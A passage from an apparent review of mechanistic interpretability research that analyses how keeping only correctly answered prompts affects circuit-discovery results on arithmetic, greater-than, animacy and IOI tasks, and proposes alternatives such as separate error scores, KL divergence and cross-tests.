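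To classify the neurons automatically, the researchers listed the prompts each heuristic should cover and compared them with the prompts that most activated each neuron. They assigned a neuron to a heuristic if the overlap exceeded 60%. This classified 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation. The figure depends on the threshold and on which heuristics the researchers thought of, and they acknowledge that people chose the categories.

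Two ablation experiments give better evidence, because they test whether the categories predict what the neurons do. When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons of one heuristic, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on the prompts the heuristic should cover, and by less on other prompts. In the second experiment, they chose which neurons to switch off for each prompt using only its numbers and its right answer. This lowered accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons from heuristics that didn't apply.

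These results show that the neurons matter where expected, but a collection of simple rules can still give exact answers. If some neurons detect a result between 150 and 159 and others detect a result ending in 8, together they determine that the answer is 158. Enough reliable rules of this kind would solve every problem in the range. Whether the mechanism amounts to a general algorithm therefore depends partly on how reliable the rules are, and researchers need to examine the model's errors to find that out.

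For this reason, Nikankin and colleagues also compared 50 prompts that the model answered correctly with 50 that it got wrong. The failed prompts had more applicable heuristic neurons on average, which suggests that the errors were not caused by too few heuristics applying. But in total, the heuristic neurons raised the logit of the right answer slightly less on the failed prompts. The researchers concluded that the model fails mainly because the heuristics promote the right answer too weakly.

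The comparison is small, and it does not show what promotes the wrong answer. If the neurons behind a particular mistake have no role in correct answers, the search for the circuit would have missed them. The result suggests that the model uses the same kind of rules when it fails, since many of these rules apply to the failed prompts.

Nikankin and colleagues also checked whether Pythia-6.9B had used a different mechanism earlier in training. They examined copies of the model saved during training, starting with the earliest one that was good at arithmetic. Switching off 25 relevant heuristic neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero in every copy, so they found no sign that the heuristics had replaced an earlier algorithm.

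All the models in the study read a number such as 226 as a single token. The method taught in school works on separate digits, and Nikankin and colleagues point out that a model reading one digit at a time might do arithmetic differently.

### Looking for the carry

Mueller and colleagues looked directly for one step of the schoolbook method, the carry, which is a causal variable in MIB. The score for locating it is interchange intervention accuracy. Researchers write the proposed algorithm as a small program with the carry as a variable. For each pair of problems, they work out what the program would answer to the first if the carry had its value from the second. They then run the language model on the first problem, replacing the activations thought to represent the carry with those from the second. The score is the share of pairs on which the language model gives the same answer as the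 program.

Half of the pairs in MIB are random. The two problems in a random pair have different carries about half the time, so the swap should change the answer in only about half of these pairs. In the other pairs, the swap should always change the answer. For example, when 17 + 75 is paired with 11 + 71, the swap should change the answer from 92 to 82, because 11 + 71 has no carry.

A method can score well above zero on these pairs without finding the carry. If its swaps have no effect, it will be right on about half of the random pairs and none of the others, so it will score about 25%. If it copies the whole answer, it will fail on nearly all the random pairs but succeed on 17 + 75, because 11 + 71 is also 82. If the other pairs of that kind work the same way, it will score about 50%.

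Mueller and colleagues tried five methods at every layer. The best result for Llama-3.1 8B was 65%, from distributed alignment search, which uses training examples to learn which directions in the activations to swap to get the predicted effect. In Gemma-2 2B, the methods reached 35% to 44% at their best layers. Mueller and colleagues describe the Gemma results as no better than chance and the Llama result as only a faint sign of success.

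These scores come from filtered data, which left out at least 35% of Gemma's addition problems. Even on the problems the models solved, the methods found little sign of a carry.

The methods did much better on other variables. On multiple-choice questions about colours, distributed alignment search scored 91% in Llama and 93% in Gemma at locating the variable for the right option's position. The poor results for addition therefore don't reflect a general inability to find variables in these models.

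Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may not compute a carry, or may represent it in a nonlinear way that these methods can't isolate. They attribute the difference between the models to tokenization, since only Llama reads a multi-digit number as one token. In a closely related model, Nikankin and colleagues found a bag of heuristics with rules based on whole numbers, which makes it more plausible that Llama doesn't compute a carry. But neither study rules out a carry in some other form.

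A high score would not have shown that the models use the exact method either. The shortcut that carries only when both units digits are at least 5 also computes a carry, and that carry is correct on every problem the shortcut solves. Swapping carries between two such problems would therefore have the same effect under both methods. To tell the methods apart, researchers would have to change the digits that determine the carry, as in the 18 + 25 example.

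The two arithmetic studies show that looking only at correct answers doesn't always make a model seem better than it is. Both kept only correct answers, but because they tested the steps inside the model as well as its outputs, neither found that it used the method taught in school.

### The greater-than circuit on other prompts

The evidence on arithmetic concerns the claim that a model has learned a general algorithm. Researchers can also test how much of a task a circuit explains by running it on prompts unlike those they used to find it. Hanna and colleagues ran their original circuit, with the rest of the model ablated, on three new kinds of prompt for which a number above the last two digits is a reasonable continuation. The full GPT-2 small handles all three well, with a probability difference of at least 69%.

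| Prompt | Share of the full model's performance recovered |
|---|---|
| The war started in the year 1732 and ended in the year 17 | 98.8% |
| The price of that [luxury good] ranges from $ 1732 to $ 17 | 88.9% |
| 1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 1732, 17 | 67.8% |

The circuit transfers almost perfectly to a differently worded sentence about years and fairly well to prices. On the list of numbers, about a third of the performance depends on other components. Path patching showed that the model uses the whole original circuit on the list, plus the MLP in layer 7 and two more attention heads. Adding these raised the score to 90.3%. This shows that the two circuits are closely related, but it isn't a transfer result, because Hanna and colleagues chose the additions by studying the new prompts.

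All three prompts have the same format as the original, in which the model completes a four-digit number after seeing another one, so the results support a claim about that format, not about comparing numbers in general. High transfer doesn't mean the model is doing the right calculation, since the circuit scores over 90% on sentences where it causes the error.

Hanna and colleagues considered whether the circuit compares numbers or looks up memorised answers, since the MLPs could have stored which years are later than each start year. The activations entering the MLPs arrange the start years in order, which was one sign of a more general method. But removing the dimensions that show this order made little difference to the model's performance. Removing all the information about the start year that a linear method could extract from the attention heads' output lowered the score only from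 81.7% to 64.7%.

Hanna and colleagues also looked at individual neurons in the layer 10 MLP. None of them computes greater-than alone, but the ten most important together produce a rough version of it. As in the bag of heuristics, many simple contributions add up to the right answer. They conclude that the mechanism lies between memorisation and generalisation, partly because the model can't do related operations such as less-than.

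### The animacy circuit on other prompts

Punzo and colleagues tested how well circuits found on filtered data transferred to new sentences, to new answers, and to both together. The new sentences, such as "Amanda was respected by some", came from BLiMP, a collection of English sentence pairs. The new answers were proper names instead of common nouns.

| Model | New sentences: full model | New sentences: circuit | New answers: circuit | Both new: full model | Both new: circuit |
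|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 85% | 95% | 69% | 86% | 5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 92% | 70% | 83% | 84% | 47% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 89% | 91% | 89% | 94% | 17% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 84% | 33% | 79% | 94% | 52% |

The percentages are accuracies. When only the answers are new, every full model has 100% accuracy because Punzo and colleagues applied the success filter again. They used 500 of Llama's 926 remaining pairs for a new search, so the 89% accuracy of Llama's circuit is based on the other 426.

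The BLiMP sentences were not filtered by success, so those tests include sentences the model gets wrong. GPT-2 small's circuit got 95% of the new sentences right, the highest accuracy of any transfer result in the table. The full model got 85%, so a perfect copy of it would have scored ten percentage points lower than the circuit did. Because the circuit was wrong on only 5% of the sentences and the model on 15%, the circuit can have reproduced at most a third of the model's errors.

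Another weakness of the BLiMP sentences as a test of animacy is that the right continuation is always a person. A circuit that ignores the sentence would get every prompt right if it always favours people, and every prompt wrong if it always favours things. GPT-2 small's change from 95% to 5% when the answers became names could partly reflect such a general preference. The original pairs guard against this by requiring the model to prefer a person for one verb and a thing for the other.

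The paper's faithfulness scores don't help settle the matter. For both tests with BLiMP sentences, they equal the circuits' scores on the original data for all four models. Punzo and colleagues seem to have reused those scores, since measuring faithfulness requires a counterfactual prompt and these sentences don't have one. They did measure faithfulness again when only the answers were new, and it ranged from 0.53 for GPT-2 small to 0.91 for Llama.

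Searching again with the new answers produced circuits that had 92% to 96% accuracy and shared many connections with the originals. The smallest new Llama circuit that met the faithfulness threshold had 1,358 connections, 1,272 of which were also in the original. Punzo and colleagues conclude that the models use a partly shared mechanism for the two kinds of answer, and say they have not found a universal animacy circuit.

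Repeating the search on the 3,076 pairs that all four models answered correctly doesn't show whether the circuits generalise to wrong answers, because it still leaves those out. For GPT-2 small, Llama and Gemma, the circuit had to be the same size as before, and over 91% of the connections were the same. Qwen's circuit shrank by about a quarter, but nearly all of its connections were also in the earlier one. Some similarity was inevitable, because the shared pairs made up 65% to 72% of each model's own filtered data.

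### When the data change the circuit

Changing the prompts often changes the circuit that a search finds. The model may use different mechanisms on different prompts, or the search may pick out different parts of the same mechanism. Two studies from 2026 reach different conclusions about these possibilities.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, kept the task of continuing a repeated sequence and changed only how common the words were. Each prompt contains a series of random words in which D follows A B C, then repeats A B C, and the model should give D. They took words from four frequency bands, plus a control set that reflected normal usage. They ran three circuit searches on each set in each of five Pythia models of different sizes, which produced 75 circuits.

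Circuits from different word-frequency bands had many different connections, but most of this variation came from the search and the sample of words, and very little from word frequency. In the largest model, Pythia-1.4b, two circuits from different bands shared on average 37% of all the connections found in either, compared with 39% for two circuits from the same band found using different samples of words.

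The circuits also worked on each other's data. In Pythia-1.4b, they averaged 88% accuracy on their own condition and 86% on the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions alone recovered almost all of a full circuit's accuracy. Bayat Makou and colleagues call the apparent difference "phantom specialization", because the circuits look specialised but do the same thing.

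Pythia-1.4b is an exception that the averages don't show. Its circuits for rarer words scored 92.1% on common words, but its circuits for common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, since the circuits for rarer words were larger and contained most of the connections in the circuits for common words. If this plausible explanation is right, a circuit found on easy inputs can leave out connections that the model needs for harder ones. Keeping only prompts the model answers correctly could have a similar effect if it mainly removes the harder inputs.

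They also swapped activations between prompts from different bands. In all but the smallest model, the output followed the inserted activation at least 94% of the time, and it made almost no difference whether the two prompts came from the same band. But the swaps worked best in late layers, where the activation may already contain the answer. The swaps show that the model represents its answer the same way for common and rare words, but they are weaker evidence that it computes the answer the same way.

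Bayat Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect different mechanisms by training small models on a task with two rules. The first token determined whether the model had to copy an answer from the prompt or recall a memorised one. Separate ablations confirmed that six models used different components for the two rules. In these models, circuits for different rules shared 21% of their connections, compared with 79% for circuits from repeated searches on the same rule. The circuits were almost perfect on their own rule but averaged 58% on the other, where choosing at random between the two rules' answers would give 50%. The tests are therefore unlikely to have missed a large difference between the frequency bands.

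Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) made larger changes to the prompts in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They created 32 versions of four tasks by changing the grammar, complexity or subject matter. IOI, for example, had versions with two or three people, and versions with letters instead of names. In another task, entity binding, a prompt lists which object is in which box and then asks what one of the boxes contains. Rai and colleagues searched for a circuit on each version and ran it on related versions in the same model, for 136 pairs in total.

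| Task | Transfer both ways | Transfer one way | No transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

A transfer counted as a failure if the circuit was less faithful than the one found on the version being tested, by more than random variation in the test data could explain. Some failures may therefore be small, but others were large. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

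Rai and colleagues regard the seven pairs with no transfer as their strongest evidence of different mechanisms. A one-way transfer could mean that one mechanism includes the other, or that two mechanisms partly overlap. It could also mean that the model uses the original circuit and a few extra components, as happened with the greater-than circuit and the list of numbers.

The results for sequence completion agree with those of Bayat Makou and colleagues, who studied a similar copying task. All nine pairs transferred both ways. The disagreement between the studies therefore seems to come mostly from differences in the tasks and in how much the prompts changed. Finding the eighth object in a list may require a different calculation, while handling rarer words does not.

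The number of connections two circuits share is a poor predictor of whether they transfer. In the study by Rai and colleagues, the typical overlap was 54% for pairs that transferred both ways, 55% for pairs that transferred one way, and 45% for pairs that transferred neither way. Even that 45% is higher than the overlap between Pythia-1.4b's largely interchangeable circuits. The searches used different methods and models, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but they show why researchers have to run each circuit on the other's prompts to test transfer.

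A single circuit can also combine several mechanisms. Rai and colleagues searched for one circuit in Llama-3.1 8B using an equal mix of addition and entity-binding prompts. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, at least as high as that of circuits found on each task separately. The separate circuits failed on each other's task, with scores of −0.17 and 0.12. Nearly all the connections in the combined circuit were also in at least one of the separate ones. High faithfulness on filtered prompts is therefore evidence that a circuit accounts for the model's behaviour on them, but not that the model handles them all in the same way.

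To separate mechanisms before searching for circuits, Rai and colleagues grouped prompts by which connections seemed to matter for each one. They tried this on the seven pairs of versions between which circuits had not transferred. In all seven, most prompts from the two versions ended up in different groups. In four, the circuit found on each group clearly worked on a different version. Random groups also showed some of this division in two of the seven. For the other pairs, the grouping was not consistently better than chance.

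Rai and colleagues also tested each model only on tasks where it had reasonable accuracy, so GPT-2 small accounts for only ten of the 136 pairs. If a model uses a different mechanism on prompts it usually gets wrong, searching each group of filtered prompts separately would probably still miss it. However, if filtering only changes which connections the search selects, that isn't evidence of a second mechanism, because the circuits found with and without the filter may be as interchangeable as those for common and rare words.

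## Reasons for the filter and ways to do without it

### The model has to be able to do the task

Mueller and colleagues recommend studying tasks that a model does well, and their case is strongest when the model can't do the task at all. If GPT-2 small never adds correctly, it has no working method of addition, and a search would return a circuit for something else. In their study of closing parentheses, Rai and colleagues looked for circuits in seven models, for each of four numbers of parentheses. They skipped six of the 28 combinations of model and number because the model never got them right, and they say activation patching can't be used in those cases.

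But a model with low accuracy on a hard task usually still gets some answers right, and some of those may come from a mechanism that works. The Colored Objects repair suggested this, and arithmetic provides broader evidence. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models the same problems in digits ("44 + 22 =") and in words ("forty-four plus twenty-two equals"). Median accuracy was 87.4% in digits, 36.4% in English words, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian.

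For each model, they located the 1% of MLP units that mattered most for problems written in digits, then estimated how much the model relied on those units for each problem written in words. In English, 12 of the 13 models relied on the units significantly more for problems they solved than for problems they failed. The same was true of 11 models in Spanish and 9 in Italian. Answers were almost always wrong when a model hardly used the units, and more likely to be right, though still often wrong, when it used them heavily. The correlations were moderate, with a median of 0.38 in English, so other factors cause much of the variation.

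This design satisfies Mueller and colleagues' requirement without discarding the prompts the model answers incorrectly. It requires two versions of a task, one easy for the model and one hard. Researchers find the circuit on the easy version, then measure how much the model uses it on the hard one. Besides arithmetic, de Varda and colleagues suggest using common and rare programming languages.

### Noise or pattern

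Nikankin and colleagues kept only prompts the model answered correctly, partly to reduce noise. A model can get 226 − 68 wrong by misreading a digit, by adding instead of subtracting, or in many other ways. If each error has a different cause, no component will have a consistent effect on the errors, and including them will make the circuit for right answers harder to identify.

In one experiment, however, including prompts the model answered incorrectly did no visible harm. De Varda and colleagues identified Llama-3.1 8B's circuit for problems written in digits twice, first using 1,600 problems the model got right, then using those plus 400 it got wrong. The two circuits predicted success on problems written in words equally well, with correlations of 0.38 in English, 0.30 in Spanish and 0.38 in Italian for both.

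Errors can also follow a pattern that an explanation should include. Zhang and colleagues examined the 137 IOI errors that the published circuit reproduced only after they added the missing heads. The circuit's inhibition heads normally steer the name movers away from the repeated name. When they gave the original circuit only the altered signal from these inhibition heads, it produced the model's wrong name on 120 of the 137 prompts.

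The object in the sentence was part of the cause of the errors. Replacing the information the added heads had read from the object, such as "bone", with what they read when the object was "snack" restored the right name on 107 prompts. Repeating the swap with the inhibition heads' output held fixed eliminated 68 of those corrections. Most of these errors therefore share a route through the model, though the errors that the extended circuit still missed may follow less consistent routes.

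Researchers can test whether errors are noise before dropping them. They could split the wrong answers at random into two halves, search for a circuit on each half, and test each circuit on the half that wasn't used to find it. If the errors have unrelated causes, neither circuit should do much better in this test than a random circuit of the same size.

### A reference for the scores

Calculating a logit difference requires a right answer, and a patching experiment requires a prediction of what the swap should do. *The Validation Gap* (2025), a study of how models check worked arithmetic, uses pairs of prompts in which just one solution contains a mistake. It keeps a pair only if the model's top token is a word like "invalid" for the flawed solution and a word like "valid" for the sound one, so a successful swap should turn one known answer into the other. Some faithfulness ratios also become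 unstable without such a filter.

The reference doesn't have to be the right answer, though. De Varda and colleagues used the model's own answers, as follows:

1. Take a problem and a counterfactual with the signs flipped, such as 44 + 22 and 44 − 22.
2. Record what the model generates for each. Suppose it says 56, which is wrong, and 22.
3. Define the score on any prompt as the log-probability of 56 minus the log-probability of 22, then rescale it to be 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual.
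4. Estimate how much the score would rise if one unit's activation from the original prompt replaced its activation on the counterfactual. Repeat for every unit.

The units with the highest estimates are those behind the 56. The researchers still drop a pair of prompts if the model gives the same answer to both, since that leaves nothing to compare, or if the prompts have different numbers of tokens. But neither rule depends on whether an answer is right.

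Tests that swap a causal variable, such as the carry in addition, compare the model's output with the output of a program the researcher writes, and that program doesn't have to give correct answers. For example, a program that drops the carry gives 32 for 18 + 24. A researcher who suspects that a model uses this shortcut can include the model's errors in the test.

### Comparing whole distributions

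Another way to do without a right answer is to compare all of the circuit's next-token probabilities with the model's. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the model gives token *k* a probability of *p*(*k*) and the circuit gives it *q*(*k*), then

KL divergence = sum over all tokens *k* of *p*(*k*) × ln(*p*(*k*) / *q*(*k*))

The result is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical. It is large if the circuit gives very little probability to a token that has a high probability under the model.

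A low divergence doesn't guarantee the same answer. Suppose the model wrongly prefers "Courtney" to "Sara", and two circuits give these probabilities:

| | Courtney | Sara | Other tokens | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 50% | 40% | 10% | 0 |
| Circuit A | 40% | 50% | 10% | 0.022 |
| Circuit B | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0.109 |

(Both circuits spread the last 10% over the other tokens exactly as the model does.) Circuit A is much closer to the model by this measure, but it gives the right answer, whereas Circuit B reproduces the model's error.

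Zhang and colleagues ran three automated searches on IOI, all designed to keep the KL divergence low without using the right answers. The resulting circuits still reproduced at most 41.7% of the model's errors under mean ablation. The model made errors on only 135 of the 13,000 prompts in the search data, so these had little influence on the average divergence.

The model answered about a third of the prompts in the docstring task incorrectly, and circuits varied in how often they reproduced those wrong answers. One circuit with 500 connections reproduced 69.4% of the model's wrong answers and 65.6% of its right ones, while another with 52 connections reproduced 37.2% of the wrong answers and 74.8% of the right ones. Using KL divergence to compare a circuit's output with the full model's makes the success filter unnecessary, but researchers still have to check whether the circuit reproduces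 the model's mistakes.

### When only success matters

A researcher who only wants to know how a model gets subtraction right doesn't need to explain its errors. The filter is a reasonable choice for this question, and none of the alternatives is needed.

The claim then has to be as narrow as the question. Punzo and colleagues describe their results as conditional on successful behaviour. They found that, on the 45% of sentence pairs that Qwen 3 4B gets right, a circuit with 1.74% of the model's connections recovers about 86% of the model's preference between people and things. Their tests don't support the broader claim that Qwen 3 4B has an animacy circuit.

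Failures can be useful even for this narrow question, because a component that behaves the same way on right and wrong answers can't explain why the model succeeds on some prompts and not on others. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025) studies errors that depend on a prompt's format. At a coarse level, the circuits for right and wrong answers shared all their main connections, but individual neurons differed. In layer 25, one neuron was five times as active for the correct answer, and another was four times as active for the incorrect one. A search on right answers alone would have found the shared connections but would not have shown that they also produce the errors.

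### Separate scores and a list of what was dropped

Researchers who keep the prompts the model gets wrong can still score them separately. Zhang and colleagues recommend splitting the prompts by whether the full model answers correctly, and using the same split for every circuit, circuit size and type of ablation. On the prompts the model gets right, the score is how often the circuit gives the same answer as the model. On the others, the circuit agrees with the model only if it gives the same wrong answer, not if it gives a different wrong answer or the right one.

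For example, a circuit might be wrong on 80% of the multiple-choice questions that the model gets wrong, but choose the same wrong option as the model on only 55%. It would choose a different wrong option on 25% and the right one on 20%. Counting only whether the circuit is wrong would put its agreement with the model at 80% instead of 55%.

Studies need to report agreement on right answers and on wrong answers, as well as the gap between them, because a smaller gap isn't always an improvement. Changing the ablation method for the hand-built docstring circuit cut the gap from 41.3 to 8.2 percentage points, but mostly by lowering agreement on right answers from 77.1% to 47.2%. Agreement on wrong answers rose only from 35.8% to 38.9%.

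Researchers who drop prompts can publish a list of them with the model's answer and the reason for dropping each. This takes little extra work because they have already run the model. An entry might read "18 + 24, answered 32, wrong answer", and another might give different token counts as the reason. Other people could then check the list for patterns that a retention rate alone doesn't show, such as a repeated word like "keys" or answers that are always too low by 10.

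### Loosening the filter

To find out how much a filter affects a result, researchers can repeat the analysis while relaxing it in stages. The animacy data would allow at least four:

1. pairs the model gets right with a margin above 0.5;
2. all pairs it gets right;
3. all pairs in which the verb shifts its preference in the right direction, even if one of the two answers is wrong;
4. all 9,532 pairs.

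Punzo and colleagues' faithfulness ratio would work for the first three stages, where the margin is positive. The fourth stage needs another measure, such as KL divergence.

Testing every circuit on the same prompts, including ones the model answers incorrectly, would also be important. Otherwise, a difference in scores could come from either the circuits or the prompts. If the four circuits did equally well on this common test, the filter would have had little effect on the search.

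Punzo and colleagues repeated their search with a stricter filter rather than a looser one, using only the pairs that all four models got right. They tested each circuit on data that had passed its own filter, and found that faithfulness changed by at most 0.035 and accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points.

### A circuit for a single prompt

Averaging can't hide errors when a circuit explains only one prompt. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2026) look for the connections behind a model's response to a single question. They rank the connections using the original question and up to nine paraphrases, build a circuit from each ranking, and keep the circuit that best matches the model on the original question.

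They describe no success filter for their main experiments, which used all 1,172 test questions in ARC Challenge and all the questions in nine subjects of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. They chose MMLU subjects on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored at least 95%, but the model they studied was the far smaller Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

At least one of their published examples is an error. In a marketing question, Llama gives the right option a probability 0.04 below the average of the three wrong ones, so it must prefer a wrong option. On a version with the question itself removed, the difference is −0.16. A circuit with 5,000 connections scores +0.10. The usual faithfulness ratio is 2.15, which looks like very strong performance, although the circuit favours the right option much more than the model does. Wu and Barez therefore use a different score:

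normalised deviation faithfulness = 1 − min(|model − circuit| / |model − baseline|, 1)

The baseline is the model's score on the altered question. Here the circuit is farther from the model (0.14) than the baseline is (0.12), so the circuit gets 0 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

On average, circuits with 1.3% of the model's connections scored about 0.6 on MMLU. Choosing the best of ten circuits raises the score but can't fully explain it. On the astronomy questions, the best of ten random circuits stayed near 0.2 until the circuits had more than 50,000 connections, ten times as many.

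The score still doesn't show that a circuit reproduces an error, because it compares the right option with the average of the wrong ones and ignores which wrong option the model prefers. Suppose A is right, and the model gives 20% to A, 60% to B and 10% each to C and D. A circuit that swaps the figures for B and C gets a perfect score even though it chooses a different wrong answer. Wu and Barez also don't report results for wrong answers separately, so *Query Circuits* includes errors but doesn't show how well its circuits explain them. Comparing the model's chosen option, rather than the right one, with the others would fix the scoring problem.

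One of their smaller experiments selected prompts by an undesirable behaviour, so it didn't require defining a right answer. They took the 50 of 986 prompts on which GPT-2 small most strongly favoured the stereotypical gender, and found a circuit with a score above 0.8 for 32 of them. Removing gender-related features found through these circuits reduced the bias only slightly, by 0.063 on average from 0.542, compared with 0.011 for the worst circuit on each prompt.

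A study can examine prompts one at a time and still exclude errors. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces a separate circuit for each indirect object identification (IOI) prompt, but only if the model predicts the right name.

### A cross-test of successes and failures

A more direct way to test whether right and wrong answers need different explanations is to find one circuit on prompts the model answers correctly and another on prompts it answers incorrectly, then run both on new prompts of each kind. Each of the four results should be scored by the circuit's agreement with the model's own answer, because that score means the same thing on both kinds of prompt.

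| Success circuit on successes | Success circuit on failures | Failure circuit on successes | Failure circuit on failures | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | High | The same components produce right and wrong answers |
| High | Low | Low | High | The model uses different mechanisms |
| High | Low | High | High | Failures involve the usual mechanism and something extra |
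| High | High | Low | High | Failures involve only part of the usual mechanism |
| High | Low | Low | Low | The failures have no common cause, or the search missed it |

The greater-than circuit would probably fit the top row on sentences that give the end of the war first, since it also produces the errors on those sentences. A component that interferes only on some prompts would give the third pattern.

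A transfer score should be judged against how well circuits transfer between sets of prompts that don't differ in any important way. Researchers can measure this by finding a circuit on each of two random halves of the successes and testing it on the other half. As a rough guide, the circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues found kept 81% to 99% of their performance when the prompts changed mainly in word frequency, but did little better than chance when the model had learned two separate rules.

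The second pattern could also arise because the failures have smaller margins, so the prompts need matching by margin, as in Zhang and colleagues' comparison. They paired errors with right answers whose margins were within 0.1 logits of the errors' margins, which was possible for 805 of 884 IOI errors but only 20 of 56 subtraction errors. On the matched IOI prompts, the hand-built circuit agreed with 94.9% of right answers and 14.8% of wrong ones. A cross-test would also need to match the prompts used to find the circuits.

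The successes and failures should also have similar wording. If the word "keys" appears in every failure and no success, the circuits may differ because of that word rather than the error. The best comparison uses pairs of sentences that differ in one word or name, where the model is right on one and wrong on the other. Each word should appear in both the successes and the failures, which is impossible if a word always leads to failure. Both circuit searches should also use the same number of prompts and produce circuits of the same size.

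Tasks with two possible answers also need a control for output bias, because a failure circuit that always gave the repeated name would produce the second pattern on IOI.

Similar biases affect multiple-choice questions. For Qwen-2.5 0.5B on ARC Challenge, Zhang and colleagues added a fitted constant to the circuit's logit for each answer letter. In a test on 169 questions, the circuit's agreement with the full model rose from 38.5% to 62.8% on questions the model got wrong, and from 59.3% to 70.3% on those it got right. Some of the circuit's apparent failure to explain errors therefore came from a general bias toward the wrong letters.

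No published study seems to have reported all four scores. Zhang and colleagues searched on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, but not on wrong answers alone. De Varda and colleagues came closer by finding a third circuit for Llama-3.1 8B on only the 400 problems in digits that it got wrong. How much the model relied on this circuit for a problem in words barely predicted whether it would solve the problem. The correlations were −0.05 in English, 0.11 in Spanish and 0.10 in Italian, compared with 0.30 to 0.38 for the circuit found on right answers.

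This suggests that the model's wrong answers depend on partly different units. But the circuit for right answers came from four times as many problems, so the circuit for wrong answers may differ only because it is a noisier estimate. Repeating the search on 400 right answers would show whether that explains the difference. The experiment also predicts only whether an answer will be right, so a cross-test would be needed to show which answer each circuit gives.
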